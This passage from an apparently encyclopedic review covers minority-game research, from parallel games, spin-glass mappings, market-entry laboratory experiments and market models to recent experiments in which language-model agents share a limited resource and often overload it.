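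Under all these rules the population freezes at the best split, with the same winners in every round. Biswas and colleagues suggest adding two agents who always choose at random, and report that everyone then wins every second round on average. This cannot be quite right for the random agents, because a random agent loses whenever the others split evenly, and the others are always close to an even split. If the 99 ordinary agents among 101 stayed at 50–49, each random agent would win only a quarter of its rounds. The two random agents would spread the wins among the others but win less often themselves.

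### More than two options

With more than two options, losers also need to know where to go. Metzler tested a game in which the least crowded of several options wins. If losers pick another option at random, the population does not reach the best split however small λ is, because with three options half the moves go to the wrong one. If agents know which option won, those who switch all move to it, even when another option was equally uncrowded. A large λ makes the population overshoot in both versions. With three options, random choice and a λ of 0.5, the shares rotate through about 26, 30 and 44 per cent.

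The Kolkata restaurant problem extends the minority game to as many options as agents. Physicists in Kolkata, among them Bikas Chakrabarti, named it after the city's cheap fixed-price eateries. Each of N restaurants serves one customer a day, and N people choose independently where to go. If they choose at random, about 63 per cent of them eat. If each person returns to yesterday's restaurant with a probability of one divided by the number of people who went there, and otherwise tries another at random, about 79 per cent eat.

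Dhar and colleagues took their rule for two sides from this problem, and they also describe a better rule for the restaurants, which people rank from best to worst. Anyone who ate yesterday moves up one rank today. Anyone who did not eat picks one of yesterday's empty restaurants and goes to the one ranked just above it. After a time of order log N, everyone eats every day and visits every restaurant in turn. The rule requires people to share one ranking and know which restaurants were empty.

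### Two sites out of many

The parallel minority game falls between the two-sided game and the restaurant games. It has many sites, but each agent can use only two of them. Biswas and a colleague introduced it in 2021 to study people's movements during an epidemic. For example, Ann may choose between sites 3 and 17, and Ben between 17 and 40. Each wins by being at the less crowded of their own two sites. In the ordinary game, an even split gives the largest number of winners. In the parallel game, an agent who switches sites changes the odds for many others who cannot use both of those sites.

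Vemula and Biswas (2025), in *Efficient strategy for Parallel Minority Games*, simulated 101 sites with an average of 21 to 151 agents each. Agents leave only when their present site, with n people, is more crowded than some comparison number c, and they do so with probability (n − c)/2n. On average, this moves half the difference. The three rules differ in what agents compare with:

| Rule | Comparison number c | Result |
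|---|---|---|
| A | The average number of agents per site | Settles fast, agents keep moving |
| B | The present crowd at the agent's other site | Settles fast, more evenly than A |
| C | The crowd at the other site when the agent was last there | Settles slowly, most evenly in larger populations, then freezes |

Under rules A and B, how evenly agents spread across sites hardly depends on the number of agents. Under rule C, they spread slightly more evenly as the population grows. When the number of agents per site rises from 21 to 151, the final variance falls by about a quarter, while the time to reach it grows roughly tenfold. If agents chose sites at random, the variance would instead grow in proportion to the average number of agents per site.

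Old information helps because agents remember the same site differently. Under rule B, everyone who could use a quiet site sees at once that it is quiet, and too many may go there together. Under rule C, their memories date from different rounds, so they arrive at different times. Later, the same memories stop the population from improving. If Ann's site has 52 people and she remembers 60 at her other one, she stays, even if the other site now has only 45, because she could find that out only by going there. Vemula and Biswas found that agents get stuck this way at sites more crowded than their alternatives.

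*Local and global optimization in Parallel Minority Games* (Biswas, Yaramati and colleagues, 2026) compared four levels of information, using 100 sites and an average of 101 agents per site. At the first level, agents know only whether they are at the more crowded of their two sites. At the second, they also know how many agents are at their current site; at the third, the average number over all sites; and at the fourth, the exact number at their other site.

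The second level gave both the most even split between the sites and the most winners. At this level, an agent at a site with n people guesses that the other site has √n fewer, and steadily reduces the guessed difference to zero over the schedule. With 100 people at its site, the agent moves with a probability of 5 per cent at the start and 2.5 per cent halfway through. The final variance was proportional to the inverse cube root of the schedule's length, so halving it takes a schedule eight times as long. The other levels stopped improving as the schedule grew longer.

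Biswas and colleagues found that agents with partial information did best, and they call this counterintuitive. The comparison is good evidence that gradually slowing the rate of switching helps, but weak evidence that knowing more does harm. Agents at the third and fourth levels had no schedule that slowed their switching, and agents at the first level began by switching almost every time they lost. An agent with full information could also ignore part of it and follow the second-level rule.

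### The parallel game as a spin glass

In Tyagi, Das and colleagues (2026), *Spin Glass Mapping of the Parallel Minority Game*, each agent i is a variable s_i, which is +1 at its first site and −1 at its second. The number of people at a site is then a constant plus or minus a half for each agent who can use it. Adding up the squared differences between each site's crowd and the average gives

E = Σ J_ij·s_i·s_j + Σ h_i·s_i + constant

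J_ij is zero if agents i and j have no site in common. If they share one, J_ij is ±1/4, with the sign that makes E higher when both agents are there. The term h_i pushes agent i away from a site that many others can use. The same formula gives the energy of a spin glass with a different magnetic field at each atom.

In the ordinary game with three agents, each pair would do best on opposite sides, but there are only two sides, so some pair must share one. Physicists call this kind of conflict frustration, and both systems have it.

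Tyagi and colleagues equate the problem with the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, the standard spin glass in which every pair of atoms interacts at random. The formula for E is exact, but this comparison is looser, because with 101 sites only about 4 per cent of pairs of agents have a site in common. The paper also treats finding the most even arrangement as being as hard as finding a spin glass's lowest energy, which in general has no known fast method. This case is easier because people can be moved along chains of sites. Suppose that site 3 has at least two more people than site 40, and that one person can move from 3 to 17 and another from 17 to 40. Making both moves leaves the number at site 17 unchanged and brings the other two closer. A planner who knew everyone's options could repeat such chains until none remained, which would give the lowest possible variance. The agents have difficulty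 because none of them can see these chains.

Tyagi and colleagues also describe frozen populations as local minima, in which no agent can do better by moving alone. This does not fit rule C, where some agents stay at the worse site because their memory is outdated. They could not explain why the energy seemed to settle much sooner than the variance in their simulations of rule C. By their formula, the energy is the variance multiplied by the number of sites, plus a constant, so the two must settle together. The apparent difference may come from plotting the curves on different scales, since the large early drop hides the small later improvements.

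An earlier paper, Tyagi, Biswas and Chakraborti (2025), *Active-Absorbing Phase Transitions in the Parallel Minority Game*, studied the same game with few agents, about one for each of its 500 sites. A site is overcrowded if it holds more than one agent. When there are more agents than sites, some agents keep moving forever. The lasting overcrowding grows roughly in proportion to the surplus (the number of agents beyond one per site) if agents compare their own two sites, and as the 0.75 power of the surplus if they compare their site with the average. Under the second rule, cutting the surplus to a tenth cuts overcrowding by a factor of only 5.6.

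Tyagi and colleagues conclude that the two rules belong to different classes of phase transition. The different powers support this, but the position of the transition is less certain. When options are assigned randomly, some groups of agents have fewer sites to choose from than members, even with one site per agent, so some must share. Overcrowding is therefore unavoidable well below one agent per site.

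### Playing in several groups at once

Zhu and Meng (2026), in *Hypergraph Minority Game with Local Hyperedge Payoffs*, let agents compete in overlapping groups. A hypergraph is a network whose links can join more than two members, and here each link is a group of k agents with its own minority game. Every agent belongs to d groups and makes one choice per round, which counts in all of them. Its payoff is the sum of the results. If Ann's choice puts her in the minority in two of her three groups, she gains two points and loses one. Each agent holds two fixed strategy tables and uses the one with the better score, instead of switching sides after a loss.

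Zhu and Meng extended the statistical physics of the original game to this case. If payoffs grow with the size of the majority, the scores lead agents to lower the sum of predictability H over all groups, in place of H for the whole population. For groups much smaller than the population, they predict a critical α of

α_c = 2d(k − 1)/k²

With three groups per agent, the formula gives 1.33 for groups of three, 0.96 for groups of five and 0.12 for groups of 51. For a single group that contains everybody, as in the original game, it gives a value near zero instead of 0.34, and Zhu and Meng treat that case separately.

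Their own simulations don't support the prediction. With three groups per agent and groups of three, five or eleven, volatility stayed close to the coin-flip benchmark at every α, without the predicted minimum. With groups of 51, it fell below the benchmark at small α, but not along the predicted curve. The average error was between 0.28 and 0.48, on the scale where coin tossing gives 1.

One explanation from Zhu and Meng is that agents balance their own groups, while volatility measures the balance of the whole population. In the evolutionary game on a ring, competition among neighbours did balance the whole population, but those agents could change their follow probabilities until stable patterns formed. Agents with two fixed tables have much less freedom to adjust to each of their groups.

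## Tests against people and markets, since 1998

Agents in the models so far follow rules that physicists devised. Economists began with rules meant to describe how people learn, worked out the outcomes those rules lead to, and then paid people to play games, mostly the market entry game, a relative of Arthur's bar problem. Each player either stays out for a fixed payoff v or enters for a payoff of v + r·(c − m), where m is the number of entrants, c is the market's capacity, and r is the amount by which each extra entrant lowers the payoff. Entering gives a higher payoff than staying out only when m is below c.

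### Why learners should sort themselves

Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, assume that each player keeps two running totals, one of the payoffs from entering and one of the payoffs from staying out. The chance of entering next time is the first total divided by the sum of both. On average, player i's chance of entering, y_i, then changes in proportion to

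y_i·(1 − y_i)·r·(c − 1 − the sum of the other players' chances of entering)

The last factor is positive when the others leave room for one more entrant.

Suppose that six players each earn 8 dollars for staying out, with c = 2.1 and r = 2. If everyone enters with probability 0.22, the entry probabilities of each player's five opponents add up to 1.1. Entering and staying out then both pay 8 dollars on average, so no player's probability tends to change. If Ann instead enters with probability 0.32, the total for each of the other players is 1.2. Entering now pays them only 7.80 dollars on average, so they begin to enter less often. Entering then pays Ann more than 8 dollars on average, so she enters even more often. This continues until some players always enter and the rest never do, which Duffy and Hopkins call sorting.

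If all six had moved to 0.32 together, entering would have paid each of them 7 dollars, and all would have fallen back towards 0.22. So a group can approach the shared probability at first and split later. Duffy and Hopkins proved that learners of this kind end up sorted with probability one, whatever the number of players, unless the capacity is a whole number. Players who also credit the action they did not take with what it would have earned end up very nearly sorted.

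Whitehead (2008), in *Three Essays on Bounded Rationality and Individual Learning in Repeated Games*, extended the proof to Arthur's bar, where the payoff drops abruptly once the bar is full. He models each person as drawing from an urn of green balls for going and red balls for staying home. The person draws a ball, does what its colour indicates, puts it back and adds more balls of that colour in proportion to the payoff. Suppose an uncrowded evening adds three balls, an evening at home two and a crowded evening one. If Ann starts with ten of each colour, her chance of going rises from 50 to 57 per cent after an uncrowded evening and to 52 per cent after a crowded one, and falls to 45 per cent after an evening at home. Averaged over going and staying, it rises to 51 per cent if the bar is uncrowded and falls to 49 per cent if it is crowded.

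If 59 people always go, any occasional visitor is at least the sixtieth and finds the bar too full. The regulars have a bad evening only on the few nights when such a visitor turns up, so their habit strengthens while the others stop going. Attendance stays near capacity, as it did in Arthur's simulation, but customers settle into fixed choices instead of continually changing their minds. Settling may take a long time, because adding three balls to an urn that already holds a thousand barely changes the odds of a draw.

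Sorting resembles segregation in the evolutionary game, and both arise partly because a player with a steady habit does well as the others adjust to it. But sorted learners settle permanently, while agents in the evolutionary game keep failing and changing strategy, so only the composition of the population is stable. Sorting is also predicted in the minority game itself. Kets reports that, under the replicator dynamic, the stable equilibria are those in which at most one player still chooses at random.

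A population can also split without anyone adopting a fixed choice. *Dynamical selection of Nash equilibria using reinforcement learning* (Nicole and Sollich, 2018) models traders who choose between two markets each round. A trader's average payoff depends on the ratio of buyers to sellers at each market, and in a very large population no single trader affects that ratio. The equilibrium therefore fixes only the average probability with which a group's members choose each market. If 40 per cent of a group should go to the first market, every member might go there with probability 0.4, or 40 per cent might always go and the rest never, or half might go with probability 0.7 and half with 0.1.

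Nicole and Sollich found that learning can lead to all three kinds of outcome, depending on how long traders remember payoffs, how strongly they respond to them and how they judge the market they did not choose. In a simulation with 20,000 traders, the distribution of preferences had one peak when traders responded weakly to past payoffs and two when they responded strongly.

### Market entry and route choice in the laboratory

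In 1998 Ido Erev and Amnon Rapoport published an experiment in which groups of 12 played 20 rounds at a fixed capacity. The number of entrants quickly came close to the equilibrium number, a result that researchers had called "magical" in earlier experiments. But the individual players did not play an equilibrium. According to Kets, their choices varied widely between players and from round to round, and experience did not reduce the variation. Players did reverse their previous choice less often as the game went on, which Duffy and Hopkins take as a sign that they were moving towards fixed choices. They consider 20 rounds probably too few to show whether players would divide into those who always enter and those who always stay out.

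Duffy and Hopkins therefore had nine groups of six students play 100 rounds, using the payoffs from the example above. In three groups, players learned only their own payoffs and did not know they were playing against other people. In three others, players knew the payoff rule and learned how many had entered. In the last three, they also saw what every other player had chosen.

The table gives averages over the three groups in each condition. The spread is the standard deviation of the number of entrants, which would be 1.02 if everyone entered at random with probability 0.22. The last column measures inequality in how often players entered, using a Gini coefficient. It is 0 if all enter equally often and 0.67 if two players always enter and four never do.

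| Information after each round | Spread, all 100 rounds | Spread, last 10 rounds | Inequality, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Number of entrants and payoffs | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Every player's choice as well | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.65 |

Over the whole session, variance in the groups with full information was about half that under random entry, while in the other groups it was only slightly lower than under random entry. Two of the three groups with full information sorted completely, one from round 54 and the other from round 85, and stayed sorted to the end. The third was completely sorted for only seven rounds. The groups with less information moved towards sorting, but none had sorted completely by the end.

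The result supports the prediction about where people end up, but not the theory of how they get there. Neither learning model uses the identity of the other players, so seeing individual choices should have made no difference, but it had the largest effect. One possible reason is that players who can see each other compete for places. In the first group to sort, three players competed for two places, and their average payoff fell to 6.20 dollars in rounds 31 to 40, until one of them gave up. The winners then earned 20 cents a round more than those who stayed out, or about 9 dollars over the remaining 46 rounds. That was half of what each had lost in rounds 31 to 40 alone, so competing left even the winners worse off.

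Players responded to more than their last loss. Those who knew the payoff rule entered more often when entry would have earned more on average in the rounds they had sat out, and their own record as entrants mattered little. Those who knew only their own payoffs relied on their record as entrants. At three of the four levels of crowding that Duffy and Hopkins compared, entrants who could see every choice entered again more often than entrants in the other conditions.

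Route-choice games come closer to the minority game because neither option is safe. Reinhard Selten and colleagues asked people to choose repeatedly between two roads that slow down as more drivers use them. Kets reports that the average number on each road was very close to the equilibrium, but that large fluctuations lasted to the end of the session, so the drivers did not settle into each using the same road every time. The hypothesis that everyone chooses at random with the same probabilities does not explain the fluctuations either, and it also failed in the entry and minority games Kets reviewed.

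Selten and colleagues identified two opposite reactions to a traffic jam. "Direct" drivers switched roads, while "contrarian" drivers stayed because they expected others to switch. Each rule makes sense only if some people follow the other. Because only some drivers move, the combination resembles the rule in which losers switch with a probability below one. The comparison is loose, because Selten and colleagues could not classify 42 per cent of their subjects. Kets suggests that some of these subjects may have followed rules with no intuitive meaning, like the random strategy tables, but they may equally have changed rules along the way. Dirk Helbing and colleagues found some evidence that players learned to take turns in route-choice games with small groups.

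### People in the minority game

Giulio Bottazzi and Giovanna Devetag had people play the minority game in the laboratory and varied what the players could see. Kets reports that players who saw each other's individual choices switched sides less often and were most likely to repeat a choice that had just won, which is the first half of the win-stay, lose-shift rule. Players coordinated significantly better when they saw the winners of several past rounds instead of only the last one, and best when the record was of intermediate length. At that length, a player's choices showed little connection with that player's own recent choices.

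Bottazzi and Devetag found that habit, a tendency to repeat winning choices, and differences between players could not fully explain this success, so they concluded that the players' strategies had also adjusted to one another. In both their experiment and one by Thorsten Chmura and Thomas Pitz, play was balanced on average but never settled into a fixed split. Chmura and Pitz found that uniform coin tossing did not explain the fluctuations in their experiment.

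Seeing individual choices may help less in a minority game than in the entry game. Kets points out that a player who visibly commits to entering a market can deter others from entering. But if all but one of the players in a minority game have committed and are split evenly between the two sides, the last player loses either way, so the others' commitments don't deter that player from choosing either side.

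Laureti, Ruch and colleagues (2003), in *The Interactive Minority Game*, put one person at a time into a game with 94 programmed agents on a website. The person saw a price chart of the last 50 rounds, in which the price moved by the net vote, and predicted the next move. The game then placed the person on the opposite side. Hundreds of people played more than 60,000 rounds at five levels:

| Level | Agents' memory | Volatility | Typical rank of the human among 95 |
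|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 7.58 | First |
| Apprentice | 3 | 3.71 | First |
| Trader | 4 | 1.46 | First |
| Professional | 6 | 0.25 | Lower half |
| Guru | Mixed | 0.24 | Lower half |

At the two easiest levels, people's choices depended on the last three and four outcomes respectively, one more than the agents could remember. They had found the patterns that Savit and colleagues detected in longer records. At the two hardest levels, they ignored the record and repeated their previous choice about 80 per cent of the time. They were not following win-stay, lose-shift, because a player who always did so would choose whichever side had just won, so their choices would depend on the record.

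Repeating a choice still earned more than choosing at random. Under the payoff −a·A, a random player loses exactly one point a round on average, because its own vote always counts against it. If the other agents adjust to a person who keeps choosing +1, their votes lean slightly towards −1, and the person loses less than a point on average. This is probably why repeating earned more. Steady players have the same advantage in the theory of sorting.

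A good player reduced volatility at the two easiest levels, and the programmed agents gained from it too. The published example comes from 1,000 rounds played by Ruch, who co-wrote the paper, so it shows expert play rather than how visitors to the site usually played. Laureti and colleagues could not detect a clear effect at the three harder levels.

### Is a market a minority game?

Many physicists used the minority game to model financial markets, with +1 for buying and −1 for selling. When buyers outnumber sellers, the price rises, so the minority who sell seem to get the better deal. In 1999, *Physicists Attempt to Scale the Ivory Towers of Finance* called the connection "only metaphorical". The game has no prices or trades, and real traders profit by anticipating the majority.

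Li and Savit explain in *Induced Minority Dynamics in a Stock Market Model* that whether the minority gains depends on the price at which trades take place. Suppose that 60 traders want to buy a share and 40 want to sell one. A market maker, a dealer who keeps trading possible, supplies the missing 20 shares, and the price rises from 100 to 102. If the trades take place at 100, every buyer immediately owns a share worth 102, so the majority wins. If they take place at 102, nobody has gained yet, and a buyer gains only if the price rises again, which requires more buyers than sellers in the next round.

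Andersen and Sornette, in *The $-Game*, published in 2003, therefore replaced the minority payoff with

a_i(t)·A(t + 1)

A trader earns points for buying now if the majority buys in the next round, and for selling now if the majority then sells. Traders therefore do best in the minority when the price is about to reverse, and in the majority when it is about to keep moving in the same direction. To show how much the payoff matters, Andersen and Sornette tracked the money of agents who played by the ordinary minority rule. The agent with the most minority points consistently did badly in money, while the agent with the fewest did relatively well.

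In the new game, which later papers call the dollar game, agents who could buy or sell without limit drove the price to infinity or to zero within a few hundred rounds. A majority that keeps buying pushes the price up, which rewards every strategy that leads to buying and so keeps the majority together. Andersen and Sornette call this a "stubborn majority" and compare it to the boom before the crash of 1929. The majority's members all grow richer on paper, at the market maker's expense.

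When each agent could hold only one position at a time, bought or sold, the price moved irregularly and resembled real price records. Whether the agents or the market maker won then depended on how many rounds the agents remembered. With 101 agents holding five strategy tables each, the agents as a group always won with a memory of one round and always lost with a memory of eleven. In longer simulations, the switch seemed to become sharp at a memory of about nine rounds. Some agents still made steady profits while the group lost.

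Yeung and Zhang point out that the dollar game produces endless trends, which real markets do not show, and that these trends disappear once agents take account of limited capital, risk or limits on holdings. The game's payoff also credits a trader with a complete purchase and sale over two rounds, although nothing in the model makes the trader sell in the second. *Instability and Information* (2015) states more generally that no payoff for a single round is consistent unless it depends on what the trader expects future prices to do.

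Traders' expectations also connect the competing payoffs. If a trader expects the next net vote to be −k·A, a partial reversal of this one, the expected payoff a·A(t + 1) becomes −k·a·A, which is the minority payoff up to a constant factor. If the trader expects the trend to continue, the sign changes and the payoff is that of a majority game. Minority players then represent traders who believe prices return to a reasonable value, and majority players represent trend followers. According to *Real payoffs and virtual trading in agent based market models*, agents who use the dollar payoff imitate whichever of these two groups they are mixed with.

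### Minority behaviour without a minority rule

Li and Savit asked whether minority behaviour could arise in a market that rewards only agreement with the next round's majority. Minority behaviour did not arise with this payoff alone, because one side stayed in the majority almost all the time. They then gave each trader a fixed opinion of what the share was worth. A trader ignored a strategy's advice to buy when the price was above that value, and its advice to sell when the price was below it.

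Suppose that buyers outnumber sellers by 20, and that the rise in price passes the valuations of 26 traders. About 13 of them had been buying and now stop. The strategies of the other 13 had been telling them to sell, and they now do. The surplus of buyers falls from 20 to −6, so the price drops, and the new payoff rewards those who wanted to sell in the first round. They were in the minority. In general, the surplus is multiplied each round by about

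1 − d/λ

where d measures how closely the traders' valuations are packed together, and λ here stands for liquidity, the number of surplus orders needed to move the price by a given proportion. The example has d/λ = 1.3. At that value the payoff rewarded the side that fewer strategies had favoured in about 78 per cent of rounds. The curve of price volatility against memory then had the same dip as in the minority game.

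To check that the rewards explained the dip, Li and Savit simulated a game that randomly rewards the minority in some rounds and the majority in others. The dip appeared as long as the minority won more than about half the time. In their market, the dip depends on d/λ and on the agents' memory. When d/λ is above 2, each reversal is larger than the move before it, and the price jumps between extremes. When agents remember about six rounds or fewer, other dynamics dominate. The agents keep trading after their money runs out, which limits how well the model represents a real market.

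Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2012), in *Coupled effects of market impact and asymmetric sensitivity in financial markets*, found a similar change in the evolutionary game. Their 101 agents each hold at most one share and trade at a price between the old and new prices. A parameter β sets the trading price, from 0 for the old price to 1 for the new. When β was below about 0.5, agents with similar follow probabilities did best, the majority won and the price swung widely. Above 0.5, the minority won, the population segregated, and the standard deviation of price changes fell from about 5 to 1.8.

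A simple case shows why the change comes at β = 0.5. Suppose most agents buy together and raise the price from 100 to 104, then sell together and bring it back to 100. With β = 0 they buy at 100 and sell at 104, a gain of 4. With β = 1 they buy at 104 and sell at 100, a loss of 4. With β = 0.5 they buy and sell at 102 and break even. The limit of one share also matters because agents who have bought must sell before they can buy again, so a wave of buying tends to reverse.

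The analogy between markets and minority games holds where something makes price moves reverse, such as traders' firm opinions about what an asset is worth or limits on how much they can hold, and where traders pay for the price change they cause. It fails when buyers can keep buying, as in a speculative boom. *Heuristics in experiments with infinitely large strategy spaces* (2020) repeats the objection that the minority payoff leaves out people who invest to sell at a profit.

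Volatility hurts traders in Li and Savit's market, much as it hurts players in the minority game, where wide swings leave fewer winners. The traders lose money because they buy from the market maker mostly when the price is high and sell mostly when it is low. If they buy 20 surplus shares at 102 and sell them back at 100, the market maker gains 40, and it would gain at least twice as much if the swings were twice as wide.

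## Language models as players, since 2024

In the newest minority game experiments, the players are large language models (LLMs), programs trained on text that choose a side by answering a written prompt. People bring different habits to the game, and the agents in earlier simulations drew their strategies at random. Many of the LLMs in a game, however, are copies of the same model with the same initial tendencies, which makes it harder for them to divide between two options.

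### Models at the bar

Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, put 20 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o on a grid with a bar in the middle. At each step an agent moves one square or stays, sends a message to agents nearby, and writes a short memory for its next step. The bar becomes uncomfortable once 12 of the 20 are inside, which matches Arthur's 60 per cent, but only the agents inside find this out. The prompt gives them no goal and no reason to go in.

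Most agents entered the bar anyway. In all ten runs of 1,000 steps, attendance climbed to 12 and settled slightly above it. Agents inside stayed in 76.5 per cent of steps when the bar was comfortable and in 42.4 per cent when it was crowded. Those who stayed through the first crowded spell had been inside longer than those who left. Takata and colleagues compare this to people who settle for a good enough result. But the bar is already uncomfortable with 12 visitors, so with attendance just above 12 it is uncomfortable most of the time.

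Agents outside stayed put in 81.2 per cent of steps when the bar was crowded and in 39.0 per cent when it was not. Takata and colleagues interpret this as waiting for room, but agents outside are not told whether the bar is crowded. The bar also fills up late in a run, when many agents still outside belong to groups that have chosen to wait, so timing may explain part of the difference. When the researchers changed the bar to a library, agents no longer gathered in groups before entering. The agents earn no points, so the experiment cannot show whether they divide themselves between the bar and outside better than agents choosing by coin toss.

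In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) studied a game without a grid or messages. Each round, three or four agents decide whether to request one unit of a resource, such as power or bandwidth, that has a capacity C of one or two units. If at most C agents request, those who requested gain a point and the others lose one. If more do, the round is an overload, and the agents who held back gain the point instead. Agents know the number of players and the capacity, and they see demand in the last five to ten rounds. Mori and Johnson ran 43 games of 30 to 100 rounds with models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and gave the agents personalities such as cautious, contrarian or optimistic.

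The baseline for the models was a group of agents who each request a unit at random with probability C/N, where C is the capacity and N is the number of agents, so that average demand equals capacity. With four agents and two units, each agent requests with probability one half, and the chance of an overload (three or four requests) is 4/16 + 1/16, or 31.25 per cent. With three agents and one unit, the probability of a request is one third, and the chance of an overload (two or three requests) is 6/27 + 1/27, or 25.9 per cent.

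In games with four agents and two units of a resource, smaller models such as GPT-3.5 overloaded the resource in 53.8 per cent of rounds, and larger ones such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 72.5 per cent. Mori and Johnson conclude that more capable models can be less safe together, but admit that the comparison is not controlled. The 43 runs differ in the number of agents, capacity, personalities and source of randomness as well as in model size, and the two percentages have no confidence intervals.

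The benchmark also rewards something other than winning as often as possible, which is what the prompt tells the agents to do. Against three coin tossers, an agent who requests wins if at most one of the others does, which happens half the time. An agent who holds back wins only if all three others request, which happens one time in eight. Each agent therefore does better by requesting more often than a coin tosser. Requesting and holding back become equally good when everyone requests with probability 0.653, and the resource then overloads in 57 per cent of rounds. The smaller models were close to this equilibrium, while the larger ones overloaded the resource more often than it predicts. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that safety and payoff can conflict, and work out the case of three agents and one unit. In that case, a fair coin gives the most winners but overloads the resource in half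 of all rounds.

Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads to similar reasoning, which makes agents request at the same time. If the choices of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, the variance of demand is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent agents. Correlation can't be the whole explanation, because the larger models also requested too often on average. With two units available, an overload takes at least three requests, so overloads in 72.5 per cent of rounds mean an average demand of at least about 2.2 units, which is more than the capacity.

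Games with one unit and three agents of the same personality support the same conclusion. Cautious agents overloaded the resource in 25 per cent of rounds, contrarians in 70 per cent, agents told that patterns repeat in 81 per cent, and optimists in 89 per cent. The typical correlation between two agents in these games was only about 0.1 by Mori and Johnson's measure of diversity. Nearly all the difference in overload rates came from how often each kind of agent chose to go.

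A clustering program sorted the 154 agents into three types:

| Type | Share of agents | Rounds with a request | Rounds in which it took part in an overload | Longest wait for a unit, in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48.1% | 84.5% | 73.7% | 35.0 |
| Aggressive | 27.3% | 58.6% | 20.6% | 10.6 |
| Conservative | 24.7% | 20.0% | 18.3% | 73.5 |

No type resembled a steady player who requests at the rate C/N. The types partly reflect the prompts, since 73 per cent of the agents prompted to be optimistic turned out to be opportunistic, and 58 per cent of those prompted to be cautious turned out to be conservative. Waits are hard to compare between games of 30 and 100 rounds.

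The average rate at which aggressive agents took part in overloads, given as 20.6 per cent, doesn't fit the other figures. Mori and Johnson count 19 of the 20 agents in their four-player large-model games as aggressive. If these are the games with overloads in 72.5 per cent of rounds, the average agent in them took part in an overload in at least 54 per cent of rounds, because each overload involved at least three of the four agents. Even if no other aggressive agent ever took part in one, the average for the type would be above 23 per cent.

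### Small models with a follow probability

Neil Johnson, whose group devised the evolutionary minority game in 1999, later applied its central idea to language models. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) describes an experiment in which seven agents share a resource with a capacity of one to six units. Their models are very small by current standards, with 124 to 410 million parameters, because Johnson is interested in cars or medical devices that cannot rely on a distant server.

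Each model reads the demand in recent rounds, for example "3, 1, 2, 4", and predicts the next number. A program adds up the probabilities that the model gives to numbers up to C. The sum, x, is the model's estimate of the chance that there will be room. The agent then requests a unit with probability

p·x + (1 − p)·(1 − x)

where p is the follow probability. If x is 0.2, an agent with p = 1 requests 20 per cent of the time, one with p = 0 requests 80 per cent of the time, and one with p = 1/2 tosses a fair coin. Agents that learn change p by small random amounts, as in the game of 1999, and the models themselves never change.

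Johnson compared five populations, adding one ingredient at a time:

| Population | Models | Follow probability | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Coin tossers who request with probability C/N | None | No |
| Learning only | Identical | Changes | No |
| Diversity only | Different | Fixed at 1 | No |
| Diversity and learning | Different | Changes | No |
| Diversity, learning and groups | Different | Changes | Yes |

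In the last population, agents with similar follow probabilities form groups, and an agent whose loyalty falls too low joins a group that suits it better. Johnson ran each population of different models 20 times at every capacity, with 500 rounds per run.

When capacity was less than about half the population, the coin tossers overloaded the resource least and the identical learners overloaded it most. Populations with both diversity and learning almost never overloaded it when capacity was above about 60 per cent. Groups reduced overloads only when the resource was scarce. In games with 15 agents, they lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points at a capacity of 40 per cent of the population and raised it by 8.9 points at 67 per cent.

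The sizes of the groups explain this. Within about 50 rounds, the seven agents usually split into three with a high p, three with a low p and one on its own. When the models predict too much demand, the followers hold back and the three opponents request. Three requests overload a resource with one or two units, but not one with four. If all seven agents moved together, demand could reach seven.

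Johnson also reports that some agents benefit from the collective failure. With a single unit, the resource overloaded in 91.5 per cent of rounds, while followers in the population with groups won 84.2 per cent of their rounds. Nearly all of those wins must have come from holding back, because an agent that requests the resource wins only when there is no overload. The followers therefore earned points but seldom got the resource.

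The results are weaker evidence against sophisticated agents than the paper's title suggests. The winning coin tossers request with probability C/N, which must be set by someone who knows both numbers, while the model-based agents know neither. A separate program does the learning and forms the groups, and Johnson leaves open whether models would form groups by themselves. The experiment also does not compare weaker models with stronger ones.

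Researchers have also trained agents without language. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) covers minority games between Q-learners, programs that estimate from experience what each choice will earn. How well they coordinate depends on temperature, which sets how often they try choices that look worse. At low temperatures, the population got stuck in partly coordinated states. At moderate temperatures, it coordinated optimally if agents valued both experience and future rewards. At high temperatures, it did worse than agents choosing by coin toss. Some randomness also helped agents who chose between fixed strategy tables by weighted chance.

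### The same news for everyone

In the games so far, agents use a record of past rounds to predict what may happen next. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) show in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* that even correct information about what is available now can lead too many agents to choose the same place.

Sixteen agents each have one job and choose between two servers. Server B can complete two jobs a round. Server A is down for two rounds and then completes six, but the status report is two rounds old and still lists A as unavailable. If a server gets more requests than it can handle, a lottery decides which jobs it completes, and the other agents must try again. Jobs expire after four rounds.

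The agents first had to discover that A was working again. When Ezaki and colleagues started them from a history in which everyone had used B, they never chose A in 1,152 decisions, even after a reminder of the rules. They began choosing A when they were given a 69-word note that A might recover and the report included each server's observation time. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna then chose A 58 per cent of the time, and copies of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 chose it 99 per cent of the time. Luna's agents completed 7.5 of eight possible jobs, while Haiku's completed only 6.1 because hardly any of them still used B.

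In a second test, nine jobs remained with one round to go, and all agents saw a true record that A had just served a request. If seven chose A and two chose B, they would complete eight jobs. If all nine chose A, they would complete six and leave B idle. Agents with identical prompts cannot take different roles, so the best they can do is choose A independently with the same probability. A probability of 0.74 gives the highest average, 7.40 jobs. At the equilibrium, where neither server offers a better chance, the probability is 0.81 and the average is 7.29.

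None of the five models reached 7.40 completed jobs. Luna, Haiku, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol sent nearly every valid request to A and completed about six jobs. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured the smaller server and completed 4.88 jobs. Sol and Opus reasoned at greater length before answering, but this did not help them spread their requests across the servers.

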